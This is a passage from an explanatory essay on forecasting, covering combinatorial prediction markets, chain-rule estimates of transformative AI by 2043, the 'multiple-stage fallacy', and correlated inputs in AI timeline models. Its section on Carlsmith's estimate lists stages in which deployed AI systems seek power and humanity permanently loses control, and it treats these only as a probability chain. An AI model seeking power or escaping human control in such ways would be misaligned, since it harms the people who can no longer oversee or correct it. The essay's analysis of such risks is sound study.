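A direct comparison has to ask the same questions with and without links between them. *An Experimental Test of Combinatorial Information Markets* describes a laboratory version in which groups of up to six people traded on as many as eight yes-or-no variables, which have 256 possible combinations. The experimenters gave each person different information and compared simple markets with combinatorial ones. In *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2008) concluded that laboratory experiments had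 confirmed that combinatorial markets were feasible and accurate. But experimenters know the true correlations in such a test because they chose them, and nobody knows the true correlation between AI and robotics milestones.

Twardy lists two other documents that bear more directly on SciCast, both available on request: a 2015 study by Olson, Twardy and Laskey that simulated markets with and without links, and the project's 2015 annual report. A simulation can show when links would help if traders behave as assumed. The project's researchers could test whether links helped real forecasters by replaying SciCast's trades with the links switched off and comparing the errors.

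Links between questions could have helped SciCast somewhat by keeping neglected questions up to date when news affected a related one. In early 2015, SciCast had about 800 questions and 200 forecasts a day, so an average question received a new forecast only every four days. Links would matter less for popular questions, because traders would soon update those anyway.

Even a clear improvement on individual questions wouldn't show that the market's joint probabilities were right. To test those, researchers would have to score forecasts for many combinations of outcomes.

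### After SciCast

SciCast depended on an IARPA programme that was scheduled to end in June 2015, and the market shut that month after losing its main funding. Its organisers hoped to reopen in the autumn with a new sponsor, but had not done so by January 2016, and by 2018 only a small demonstration site was left. The market was also expensive to run. Hanson said that a research project testing new technology costs much more than an ordinary market would.

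Forecasters can still answer conditional questions on Metaculus, which introduced conditional pairs in 2022. For each pair, they estimate the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't, and Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. Our forecaster could put the probabilities from a pair on AI and robots directly into the chain rule.

Such a pair of conditional questions is not part of a network like SciCast's, so its forecasts can become inconsistent with those on related questions. Suppose the crowd gives the AI milestone a probability of 0.5, and the robotics milestone 0.4 if the AI milestone occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. The overall probability of the robotics milestone should then be 0.3. If a separate question puts it at 0.4, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong, but no software corrects it. A forecaster should check for such inconsistencies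 before combining numbers from several questions.

Platforms that earn money from betting have little reason to offer joint technology forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, notes that many important questions are conditional, hard to settle or about the distant future, while sports betting is far more lucrative. Joint technology forecasts have all three drawbacks. A trader who bets in 2026 on what widely used BCIs would mean for robots by 2040 might wait 14 years for an answer. If BCIs have only a 10% chance of becoming widely used, there is a 90% chance that the market would cancel the bet.

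## Why is multiplying a chain of steps disputed?

Forecasters who have no market or crowd to consult can estimate every conditional probability themselves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They divided the arrival of transformative AI into ten steps, multiplied the probabilities of the steps and got 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had won one of SciCast's top prizes.

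Most of their critics accept the multiplication. They dispute how much each probability should rise once the earlier steps have succeeded, and whether all ten steps have to happen.

### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define "transformative AGI" as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable work at roughly the cost of a human or less.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
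|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
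| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The cost step lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that an early AGI might need from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. They think software and hardware together would have to become roughly 100,000 times more cost-efficient to bring the cost down to $25 an hour.

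Robots are in the chain because the definition includes physical work. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders said that an AI that hired people for manual jobs would not have automated those jobs. He also argued that existing robot bodies could not do most human jobs even with a human-level AI in control. He pointed out that companies could pay people around the world about $1 an hour to operate robots remotely, yet rarely do. This is some evidence that hardware is an obstacle, though remote operators have already used robots to do some household chores.

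The chip step depends on how much computing the AI needs, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders averaged their estimates over a wide range of possible needs to get 46%. They argue that any transformative AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors, which come from expensive factories. Sanders doubted that AGI could speed up factory construction much by then. If training the first AGI took 10³⁰ operations or more, the factories would have to exist before the AGI did.

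The seventh step, delay caused by AI, covers the possibility that a superintelligent AI, still too expensive for general use, warns people to slow down and they listen.

### How conditioning changed the numbers

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying them follows the chain rule and does not assume independence. One reader objected that cheap AI and large-scale chip production are strongly correlated. Sanders agreed, and replied that the 46% forecast for chip production already took this into account. His unconditional forecast would have been much lower.

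An invented example shows how large such an adjustment can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI needs little computing. If it does, the cost step has a 70% chance of succeeding and the chip step 52%. If it needs a lot, the chances are 2.5% and 5%. Overall, the cost step has a 16% chance and the chip step 14%. But if the cost step succeeds, AGI probably needs little computing, so the chance of the chip step rises to 46%.

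Conditioning also made some later steps less likely to succeed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI has higher risks of disruptive regulation, war and engineered pandemics than other worlds, though a lower risk from natural pandemics. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 in such a world at 40%, and the chance that war derails progress at 30%. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would give too high an answer for these steps, as it would for robots and BCIs competing for investors.

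Conditioning on AI progress can raise or lower the estimated risk from regulation, and the right conditional probability has to include both effects. Powerful AI gives governments more reason to regulate, which is why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the risk. But strict regulation would also slow work on algorithms and chips, so if that work has succeeded, strict regulation probably didn't come early, as another reader pointed out.

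### One trend or several steps?

The first five steps may have a common cause. Better algorithms, faster learning, lower costs and better robot control could all come from the same general progress in AI, and that progress would also attract money for chip factories. If so, a forecaster who assumes that the first two steps have succeeded should be much more optimistic about the next three.

Critics thought 16% was far too low for the cost step because an AI that learns faster than people could help make AI cheaper. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI, and that this was among the most important considerations in forecasting it.

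Sanders expected a smaller effect. If AI automated half the work at OpenAI, which then had about 400 employees, its staff could do the work of 800. He didn't think this would transform progress, because researchers would still need computing power for their experiments and the remaining human work would slow them down. He argued that even human-level AI at human cost might not change much at first, since companies could already hire millions more clever people and chose not to.

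Sanders suggested that the speed of AI self-improvement was their biggest disagreement, and Christiano agreed. Evidence from 2026 partly supports both. Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of AI progress takes about ten times the research labour, which fits Sanders's view that doubling the labour would achieve little. But METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI had already caused a large acceleration by 2026, well before anyone had built transformative AGI as the paper defines it.

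### Does every step have to happen?

Multiplying even perfect conditional probabilities gives the wrong answer if some steps are unnecessary. Christiano compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above its average by requiring each number to be above its own average. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, the sum is above average half the time, but all five numbers are above average only 1/32 of the time, or about 3%.

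Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. Christiano answered, correctly, that this did not help. The chain rule correctly gives 3% for all five numbers being above average, but the forecaster wanted to know about the sum, and one very high number can make up for several low ones. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and a very capable AI might manage with today's robot bodies.

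The paper allows for some of this. Its cost step combines software and hardware, and its chip step averages over different computing needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say they chose generic steps to avoid ruling out particular algorithms or technologies. The robot step is harder to defend as a separate condition, because how good the robots must be depends on how good the AI is. A forecaster who only cares about AI that can do remote work should leave out the robot step, though the total would still be only 0.7%.

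The last five steps have a different problem. They cover disruptions that could stop transformative AGI, but no step covers surprises that could bring it about. Sanders explained that the first five steps give the chance of success without any disruption, and the last five give the chance that no disruption spoils it. The full formula has another term:

P(AGI) = P(on track) × P(no derailment given on track) + P(off track) × P(rescue given off track)

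The first term is 0.0106 × 0.377 = 0.004, or 0.4%, which is the paper's estimate. A critic proposed three developments that could put AGI back on track: an international race to build it, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the second term is about 0.14 and the total rises to more than 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is 3.3%, about eight times the paper's estimate.

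Those percentages are guesses, and a rescue may be much harder than a derailment. If progress is decades behind schedule, a boom in the late 2030s won't be enough. But the authors agreed that they had not explicitly assigned these scenarios a probability, and that doing so would make their numbers much higher. This is a serious weakness in a forecast of 0.4%, because even a small probability for the omitted scenarios can exceed the whole estimate.

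### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, had described the general problem in 2016. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four. At 50% each, his chance of surviving the last two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

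Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy and attributed it to three mistakes. The most important is failing to condition properly on the earlier stages. Even people who know they should do this find it hard to adjust their estimates enough, he argued, because imagining a surprising success affects them less than seeing one. People also overlook other ways to reach the outcome. Finally, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, and a sceptic who wants a low number has a motive to do so.

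The first mistake can cause a large error. Suppose Silver had thought it equally likely that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. The chance of surviving any one stage, taken by itself, is 50%, and multiplying six of these together gives 1.6%. But surviving the first stage is evidence that Trump is strong, so his chance at the second rises to 82%, at the third to 89%, and then to almost 90%. His chance of surviving all six is therefore about 27%. Trump's strength plays the same role as the choice of coin in the mystery coin example.

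Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded one error of this kind. Much of their war risk came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made all the most advanced AI chips. But the war step assumes that chip production is already on its way to a massive expansion, in which case Taiwan might matter much less. Sanders said their estimate may have stayed too close to the existing distribution of factories. Correcting it would not change the total much, since removing the war risk entirely raises it only from 0.40% to 0.57%.

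They deny committing the fallacy in general. They acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low, but say they looked for parallel routes and took conditioning seriously. They also used the same framework to estimate a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. Ten steps must average about 91% each to multiply to 41%, so they were willing to use high probabilities when the deadline was later.

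### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

The same dispute arises over forecasts of disaster. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI that makes and carries out plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
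| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

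Unnecessary stages are probably a smaller problem in Carlsmith's argument than in the 2043 forecast, because it is hard to see how AI could take power unless most of his stages happened. But people might, for example, lose control to a huge network of AI systems even if each system behaved as its designers intended, which would make his third stage unnecessary.

A more serious concern is that forecasters may update too little on earlier stages. For example, if AI abilities can jump suddenly, designers are more likely to fail to make AI safe (the third stage), and AI is more likely to be able to take over (the fifth). A forecaster who assumes the third stage has happened should therefore give more weight to sudden jumps when estimating the fifth. It takes deliberate effort to reconsider such a general belief while answering a narrow question.

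One critic found that reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a high probability to one stage tended to give high probabilities to others. The critic warned against relying on this result, which came from a small group. It also measures disagreement between people, which differs from the dependence within one person's beliefs, as Anna, Ben, Carla and David showed.

It does matter to a reader who is unsure which reviewer to trust, as it did with Anna and Ben. The error grows as the chain gets longer. If one reviewer gives each of the six stages 90% and another gives each 40%, the average of their totals is 27%, but averaging their answers at each stage before multiplying gives only 7.5%.

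### In defence of multiplying

These objections don't refute the chain rule, which holds for any number of steps. A reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "fallacy" conflates breaking a forecast into stages with making mistakes while doing so. A critic can use the name to dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it.

Jeff Kaufman made a similar complaint after Yudkowsky used his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, though he hadn't made this clear, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also denied looking for reasons to doubt cryonics, saying he would love it to work.

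Another reader defended Yudkowsky's point about updating. By Kaufman's numbers, a person's preservation had only about a 3% chance of going well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman would then have had to reconsider nearly every later step in a chain of about 30.

There is little systematic evidence on whether multiplying a chain of steps gives worse forecasts than other methods. Kaufman wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Businesses also use it to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, but they can measure each step on thousands of customers. Silver's forecast is weak evidence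 against the method, because Yudkowsky chose it when Trump was already winning, and events with a well-judged 2% chance sometimes happen.

### The opposite error

Listing many alternative routes can make an event look too likely, just as listing many steps can make it look too unlikely. Suppose a forecaster thinks of ten ways to reach an AI milestone and gives each a 10% chance. Adding the chances gives 100%, which is correct only if no two routes can succeed together. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it could be as low as 10%.

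Small overestimates also accumulate. If the true chance of each independent route is 5%, the correct total is 40% instead of 65%. The combined chance of the three rescues proposed for the 2043 forecast could likewise be less than 14%, because a race between countries and an investment boom might well occur together. A critic could also push the total as high as she liked by adding more rescues at 5% each.

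Pessimists about AI can make either error, by listing many ways for AI to go wrong or many things that must go right. If safety requires 24 things to go right and each has a 95% chance given the others, the chance of safety is only 29%. For safety to have a 90% chance, each would need about a 99.6% chance. That seems overconfident for a single step, but it may be reasonable if all 24 have the same cause.

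Our forecaster can check for both errors by estimating the opposite outcome with a separate chain. Suppose she gets 5% for catastrophe from Carlsmith's stages, but thinks avoiding catastrophe requires six things, each with an 80% chance. The second chain then gives a 26% chance of safety and a 74% chance of catastrophe. At least one chain must be wrong, and she should look for unnecessary steps or poor conditioning before she trusts either number.

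### How sensitive is the 0.4%?

The forecast multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so raising any one of them by half raises the total by half. Robots alone therefore make little difference to the total.

| Change to the 2043 forecast | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots from 60% to 90% | 0.6% |
| No risk of derailment at all | 1.1% |
| Cost from 16% to 80% | 2.0% |
| Learning, cost, robots and chips all at 80% | 9.3% |
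| The same, with no risk of derailment | 25% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that getting above 10% seemed to require unreasonably high probabilities, and that even 3% seemed unlikely. Whether 80% is unreasonable for each of four steps in a row depends on how the steps are related. Four estimates of 80% look optimistic if the steps are separate engineering problems, because solving one doesn't make solving the next much more likely. But if the steps mostly depend on how fast AI improves, 80% could be a cautious estimate for the later ones.

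The cost step matters most, and it depends on a disputed comparison with the brain. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower his estimate of how much computing the brain does by a factor of 10 to 100. That would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability and bring the total to between 0.65% and 0.9%. He didn't expect the later steps to change much, because their probabilities were already conditional on the cost step succeeding.

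### What has changed since 2023?

Recent evidence bears most directly on the cost step. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, which also compared AI's computing needs with the brain's. According to a passage quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the review's main finding was that both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing, but algorithms improved by 200% a year, much faster than either had assumed. At that rate, efficiency triples every year, and algorithms alone would provide a 100,000-fold gain in about ten and a half years. The trend may not last that long, especially if growth in computing power slows, but it makes 16% look low.

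Physical work is still far from the $25 target. In one test, GPT-6 Astra spent four hours and $55 putting pens in a holder, which a person might have done in a minute. At that rate, an hour of human work would cost about $3,300.

GPT-6 Astra is also relevant to the learning and robot steps, because it controlled robot arms without robot-specific training. So is a Generalist AI model that can attempt a simple task after one short demonstration. In 2023, Sanders doubted that AI would learn physical skills quickly, because self-driving cars were taking longer to learn than teenagers. He said he would become much more optimistic if, by 2030, such cars could quickly learn to drive in new places with different signs and rules. The new robot results are a similar kind of evidence, though the success rates are still too low for most jobs.

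The rapid growth in chip sales and data centres supports the chip step. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already assumed that factories and power plants would be built far faster than in 2023, so the growth should raise their 46% estimate for that step only if it is faster than they assumed.

A few more years of data can't change the probabilities of the war, pandemic and depression steps much, because these events are rare. If the 30% risk of a derailing war was spread evenly over 20 years, three and a half years without one would raise that step from 70% to about 75%. The regulation step could fall, since faster progress gives governments more reason to intervene. If our forecaster set the learning, cost, robot and chip steps at 80%, lowering the regulation step from 70% to 50% would reduce her total from 9.3% to 6.6%.

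## How do AI timeline models treat linked uncertainties?

Most AI timeline models estimate how long each step will take, so a slow step only delays the result, whereas a chain of yes-or-no steps fails if any step fails. The same causes may affect several steps, so modellers have to decide whether one step taking longer than expected means that the others will too.

### Simulating an arrival date

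Modellers usually combine uncertain quantities by Monte Carlo simulation. As in cross-impact analysis, a computer simulates thousands of futures and counts how often a milestone arrives by a given date. For each future, it draws a value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the arrival date from those values.

When the computer draws values for a model's uncertain quantities, it can draw each one separately or link them, so that a high value for one tends to come with high values for others. Even if it draws every value separately, the forecast dates can still be correlated if the equations make several of them depend on a shared driver, such as growth in computing power.

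To get a joint probability, our forecaster would find the share of simulated futures in which all her milestones arrive in time. She needs the dates of all the milestones in each simulated future to do this.

### The seven gaps in the AI 2027 model

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of its supporting documents, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

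Their "benchmarks-and-gaps" model starts with the date when AI will match roughly the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. These are Lifland's estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

| Gap | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 2 to 144 |
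| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| Specialising in a company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 1 to 48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1 to 30 |

The simulation adds the seven lengths, then shortens the total because AI increasingly speeds up its own development. It also allows for slower growth in computing power and for companies having better models than they have released. Lifland's median date was December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to after 2050.

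Lifland and Jurkovic sample the gap lengths with a positive correlation because the difficulties of the gaps are "likely correlated". They use a Gaussian copula, which draws a set of normal variables with a latent correlation of 0.7 and converts each into a percentile for one gap. If the gap for complex codebases lands at the 90th percentile, it takes 18 months, and the gap for working without tests will probably be long too.

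The 0.7 is given without data or a source, so it appears to be a judgement. Epoch AI has found median correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between scores on different AI benchmarks, meaning that AI models with high scores on one benchmark tend to have high scores on others. This could happen simply because newer models are better at everything, and it doesn't show whether a longer-than-expected delay on one skill predicts a delay on another.

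### What correlation does to a sum

Correlation doesn't change the average of a sum, as we saw with the expected number of milestones, but it does change the spread. If n quantities all have the same standard deviation s and the correlation between every pair is r, then

standard deviation of the sum = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

For seven gaps with a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the total is √5.2, or about 2.3, times what it would be under independence. It is larger because correlated gaps tend to be long together or short together, so a long gap is less often offset by a short one.

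For example, suppose there are seven gaps, and the length of each follows a bell curve with an average of six months and a standard deviation of two months.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 42 months | 42 months |
| Standard deviation of the total | 5.3 months | 12.1 months |
| 80% range for the total | 35 to 49 months | 27 to 57 months |
| Chance that the total is under 30 months | 1% | 16% |
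| Chance that every gap takes under six months | 0.8% | 21% |

The last row shows a joint probability like those in earlier sections, and correlation raises it 26-fold. Correlation also makes a very early or very late arrival much more likely.

The factor of 2.3 is too high for Lifland's own estimates. The model uses lognormal distributions for the six gaps after the first, so the logarithm of each length follows a bell curve and a few lengths are extremely long. A latent correlation of 0.7 between two such gaps gives a correlation of only about 0.44 to 0.61 between their lengths in months. Also, two of the six gaps account for most of the uncertainty. The correlation therefore increases the standard deviation of the six gaps' combined length by only about half.

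With such lopsided distributions, correlation can also change the median, which is the figure forecasters usually quote. Suppose two gaps each have a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking 12. The average total is 12 months whether or not the gaps are correlated. If they are always both short or both long, the total has a 60% chance of being four months, so the median is four months. If they are independent, the chance that both are short is only 36%, and the median is 14 months.

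In Lifland's estimates, the medians of the six lognormal gaps add up to 24.5 months, while their averages add up to about 68. The median total would be 24.5 months if the gaps were perfectly correlated, but longer if they were independent, because at least one gap would often be unusually long. Setting the correlation at 0.7 therefore probably made the median date earlier than it would have been under independence, without changing the average total.

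### What a critic found

In mid-2025, a computational physicist published a detailed critique of the code and its assumptions. One objection concerned a simpler version of the model, which extrapolates the time horizons that METR measures. In this version, Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its initial length.

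Someone tested an AI timeline model by changing its starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around 2026. Lifland's explanation was that the starting time horizon and the chance of accelerating growth are not independent. Anyone who lowers the time horizon should also lower the chance of acceleration, because the case for acceleration is stronger when AI can already do long tasks. The original code did not make this adjustment automatically, but Lifland's May 2025 revision made acceleration more likely as time horizons grow.

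The critic also objected that the 10% was fixed, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. Fixing a number treats it as certain, which can make the range of dates too narrow. Lifland's revision made this number uncertain, but that moved the median by only about a month. Better modelling of diminishing returns to research moved the median by eight months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model and 13 months in the simpler one. All the changes together moved the two medians to March 2030 and February 2029.

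The dates Lifland and Jurkovic gave for matching the best human score on RE-Bench also didn't fit their own forecasts of time horizons. The two measure much the same progress, so they should not vary independently. Lifland agreed that the analysis was useful and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out.

Lifland and his *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and put the chance by the end of that year at roughly 25–40% in the revised models. They accepted that the formula for accelerating growth was fairly arbitrary, but argued that leaving out an important factor for lack of data would be worse. Lifland also conceded that so many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust the forecasts.

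That concession also applies to the correlation. Without data, a modeller can defend 0.4 or 0.9 about as easily as 0.7. Running the simulation with several values would show how much the choice affects the results.

### Early arrival and fast takeoff

In December 2025, the group replaced both versions with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model forecasts when AI will automate coding, when it will match the best human researchers, and how quickly it will then become superintelligent. Matching the best researchers depends on "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them.

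The modellers specified correlations between how fast AI improves at coding and how fast it improves at research taste. Some other quantities affect progress both before and after AI automates coding. As a result, simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives early tend to have a fast takeoff, meaning a short time from automated coding to superintelligence.

In 17% of all simulations in the published results, improvements in research taste alone would speed up progress at least as much as the median *AI 2027* settings implied. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% show this acceleration. The dependence ratio between a superhuman coder in 2027 and such rapid acceleration is therefore about 2.

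Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is real. If AI takes longer to automate coding, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast. In that case, late arrival would tend to occur with fast takeoff, and the correct dependence ratio could be below 1. The simulation can't settle this, because its correlation partly reflects the modellers' assumptions.

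A mistake in a model's structure affects every simulated future, so running more simulations doesn't reduce the error. The December model's median date for a superhuman coder was about three to five years later than the simpler *AI 2027* model's, depending on the version. Changes to the model shifted the group's views more than new evidence did. One cause of the shift was a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before reaching the milestone. Lifland's own median for automated coding was mid-2032, compared with late 2030 in the model, mainly because he allowed for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

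### A model with independent inputs

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model by Kwa with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa draws all eight independently, but he uses them to calculate how much research output rises with more labour and how much it rises with more computing power, and these two quantities are still linked.

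Kwa draws the sum of the values for labour and computing, and labour's share of that sum. If the sum is 0.9, a labour share of 20% gives 0.18 for labour and 0.72 for computing, while a share of 30% gives 0.27 and 0.63. For a given sum, a higher value for labour always means a lower one for computing, although Kwa never specified a correlation.

Drawing the other parameters independently could matter most for late dates. Kwa finds that automation of AI research would slip past 2036 only if software improvements became much harder to find and research automation also increased unusually slowly as AI improved. If each had a 10% chance (an illustrative figure, not Kwa's), both would happen in 1% of futures under independence, but in about 3.2% with a latent correlation of 0.5. Independent draws could therefore understate the chance of a long delay.

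Kwa objects that a single parameter in the larger model, which controls whether growth in time horizons accelerates, can move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. When one uncertain parameter has that much effect, correlations among the others may change the range of dates very little.

### When several methods agree

The group has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) supplemented time horizons with two more ways of estimating how capable an AI must be to automate coding: company revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

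Using a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

These inputs may well be linked, since the evidence for two of them comes partly from the same surveys of Anthropic's staff. If current uplift is only 1.5 and the gain doubles every seven months, automated coding is about 37 months away. If low uplift usually goes with slow growth, a simulation that drew uplift and growth rate separately would produce this combination too rarely.

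The three methods gave nearly the same date, but they all use the same underlying model, the same forecasts of computing power and labour, and guesses by the same person. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", and became slightly more confident. Their agreement deserves some weight, but much less than agreement between three unrelated methods would. If three estimates have equally large, independent errors, the error in their average is typically about 58% as large as the error in one. With a correlation of 0.7 between the errors, it is 89% as large.

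The group's formula for combining the methods avoids this problem because it is a weighted mixture, in which each simulated future uses one method. A mixture doesn't become narrower just because the methods agree, so the independence assumption affects only Kokotajlo's extra confidence.

Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too high, so he reduced it to 60%. He did this by giving less weight to the simulated futures in which automated coding came early, which also changed his forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks. Our forecaster could use the same method.

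Suppose such AI arrives by 2032 in half of the futures with automated coding by 2030, and in 5% of the others. Lowering the probability of automated coding by 2030 from 70% to 60% then lowers the probability of such AI by 2032 from 36.5% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05) to 32% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05). A forecaster who changed only the first probability would ignore the link between the two.

New evidence about one quantity can also shift several milestones together. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their agreement depends heavily on METR's estimate, so if it is wrong, their forecasts are all likely to be wrong in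 the same direction.

Since August, the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically possible. These forecasts leave out regulation that might delay AI and robots together, so anyone making a joint forecast would have to add that link.

### Multiplying uncertain probabilities

Correlated inputs have a different effect when a model multiplies them. For two uncertain quantities X and Y,

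average of XY = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

The covariance of X and Y is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If X and Y tend to be high together, the covariance is positive, and multiplying their averages underestimates the average of their product.

In 2022, a health economist ran into the problem of linked uncertainties when simulating Carlsmith's six stages towards an AI catastrophe. The economist adapted the stages to cover only catastrophes from out-of-control AI, with no deadline, and used answers from 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer at random for each stage, with a separate pick each time, then multiplied the six answers. The risk was below 3% in about half the simulations and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

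This procedure mixes different people's answers, so it removes any tendency for the same person to be pessimistic about every stage. One critic imagined two people, one who gives each stage a 10% chance and one who gives each a 99% chance. For two stages, multiplying the average answers gives 0.545 × 0.545 = 0.297. The correct result is the average of each person's own product, 0.495, which is higher by the covariance of 0.198. For six stages, the correct result is 47%, but mixing their answers gives 2.6%.

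As with Anna and Ben, the link arises because a reader doesn't know whom to trust, so carefully worded conditional questions don't prevent this error.

The essay's author called this the strongest argument against the method, but found that the correlations between respondents' answers were fairly small and mostly involved one stage, the difficulty of making AI safe. Another reader suggested checking this directly by multiplying each person's six answers together and comparing the results.

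| | Mixed answers | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary average | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary average. Missing answers may explain some of the difference. The author thought an error of this size was tolerable when the estimates already varied by a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether very low risks are plausible, but not for someone who needs a single probability.

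The choice of average matters even more. The headline figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds from all the simulations and takes a root, so very low estimates pull it down sharply. A critic used the example of a bet that wins only if two coins both land heads to show why this is a poor guide to decisions. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or 98% chance of landing heads. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, so a gambler should treat it as 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which could lead her to turn down a good bet.

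The author replied that either average was defensible and that the full range of results mattered more than any single number. But our forecaster needs a single joint probability, so she should use the ordinary average and keep each person's answers together. She might instead mix answers from different people if the answers are correlated only because some people habitually choose high numbers and others low ones. Mixing would remove some of that bias, but it would also remove any real disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

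## What joint forecast do today's published numbers support?

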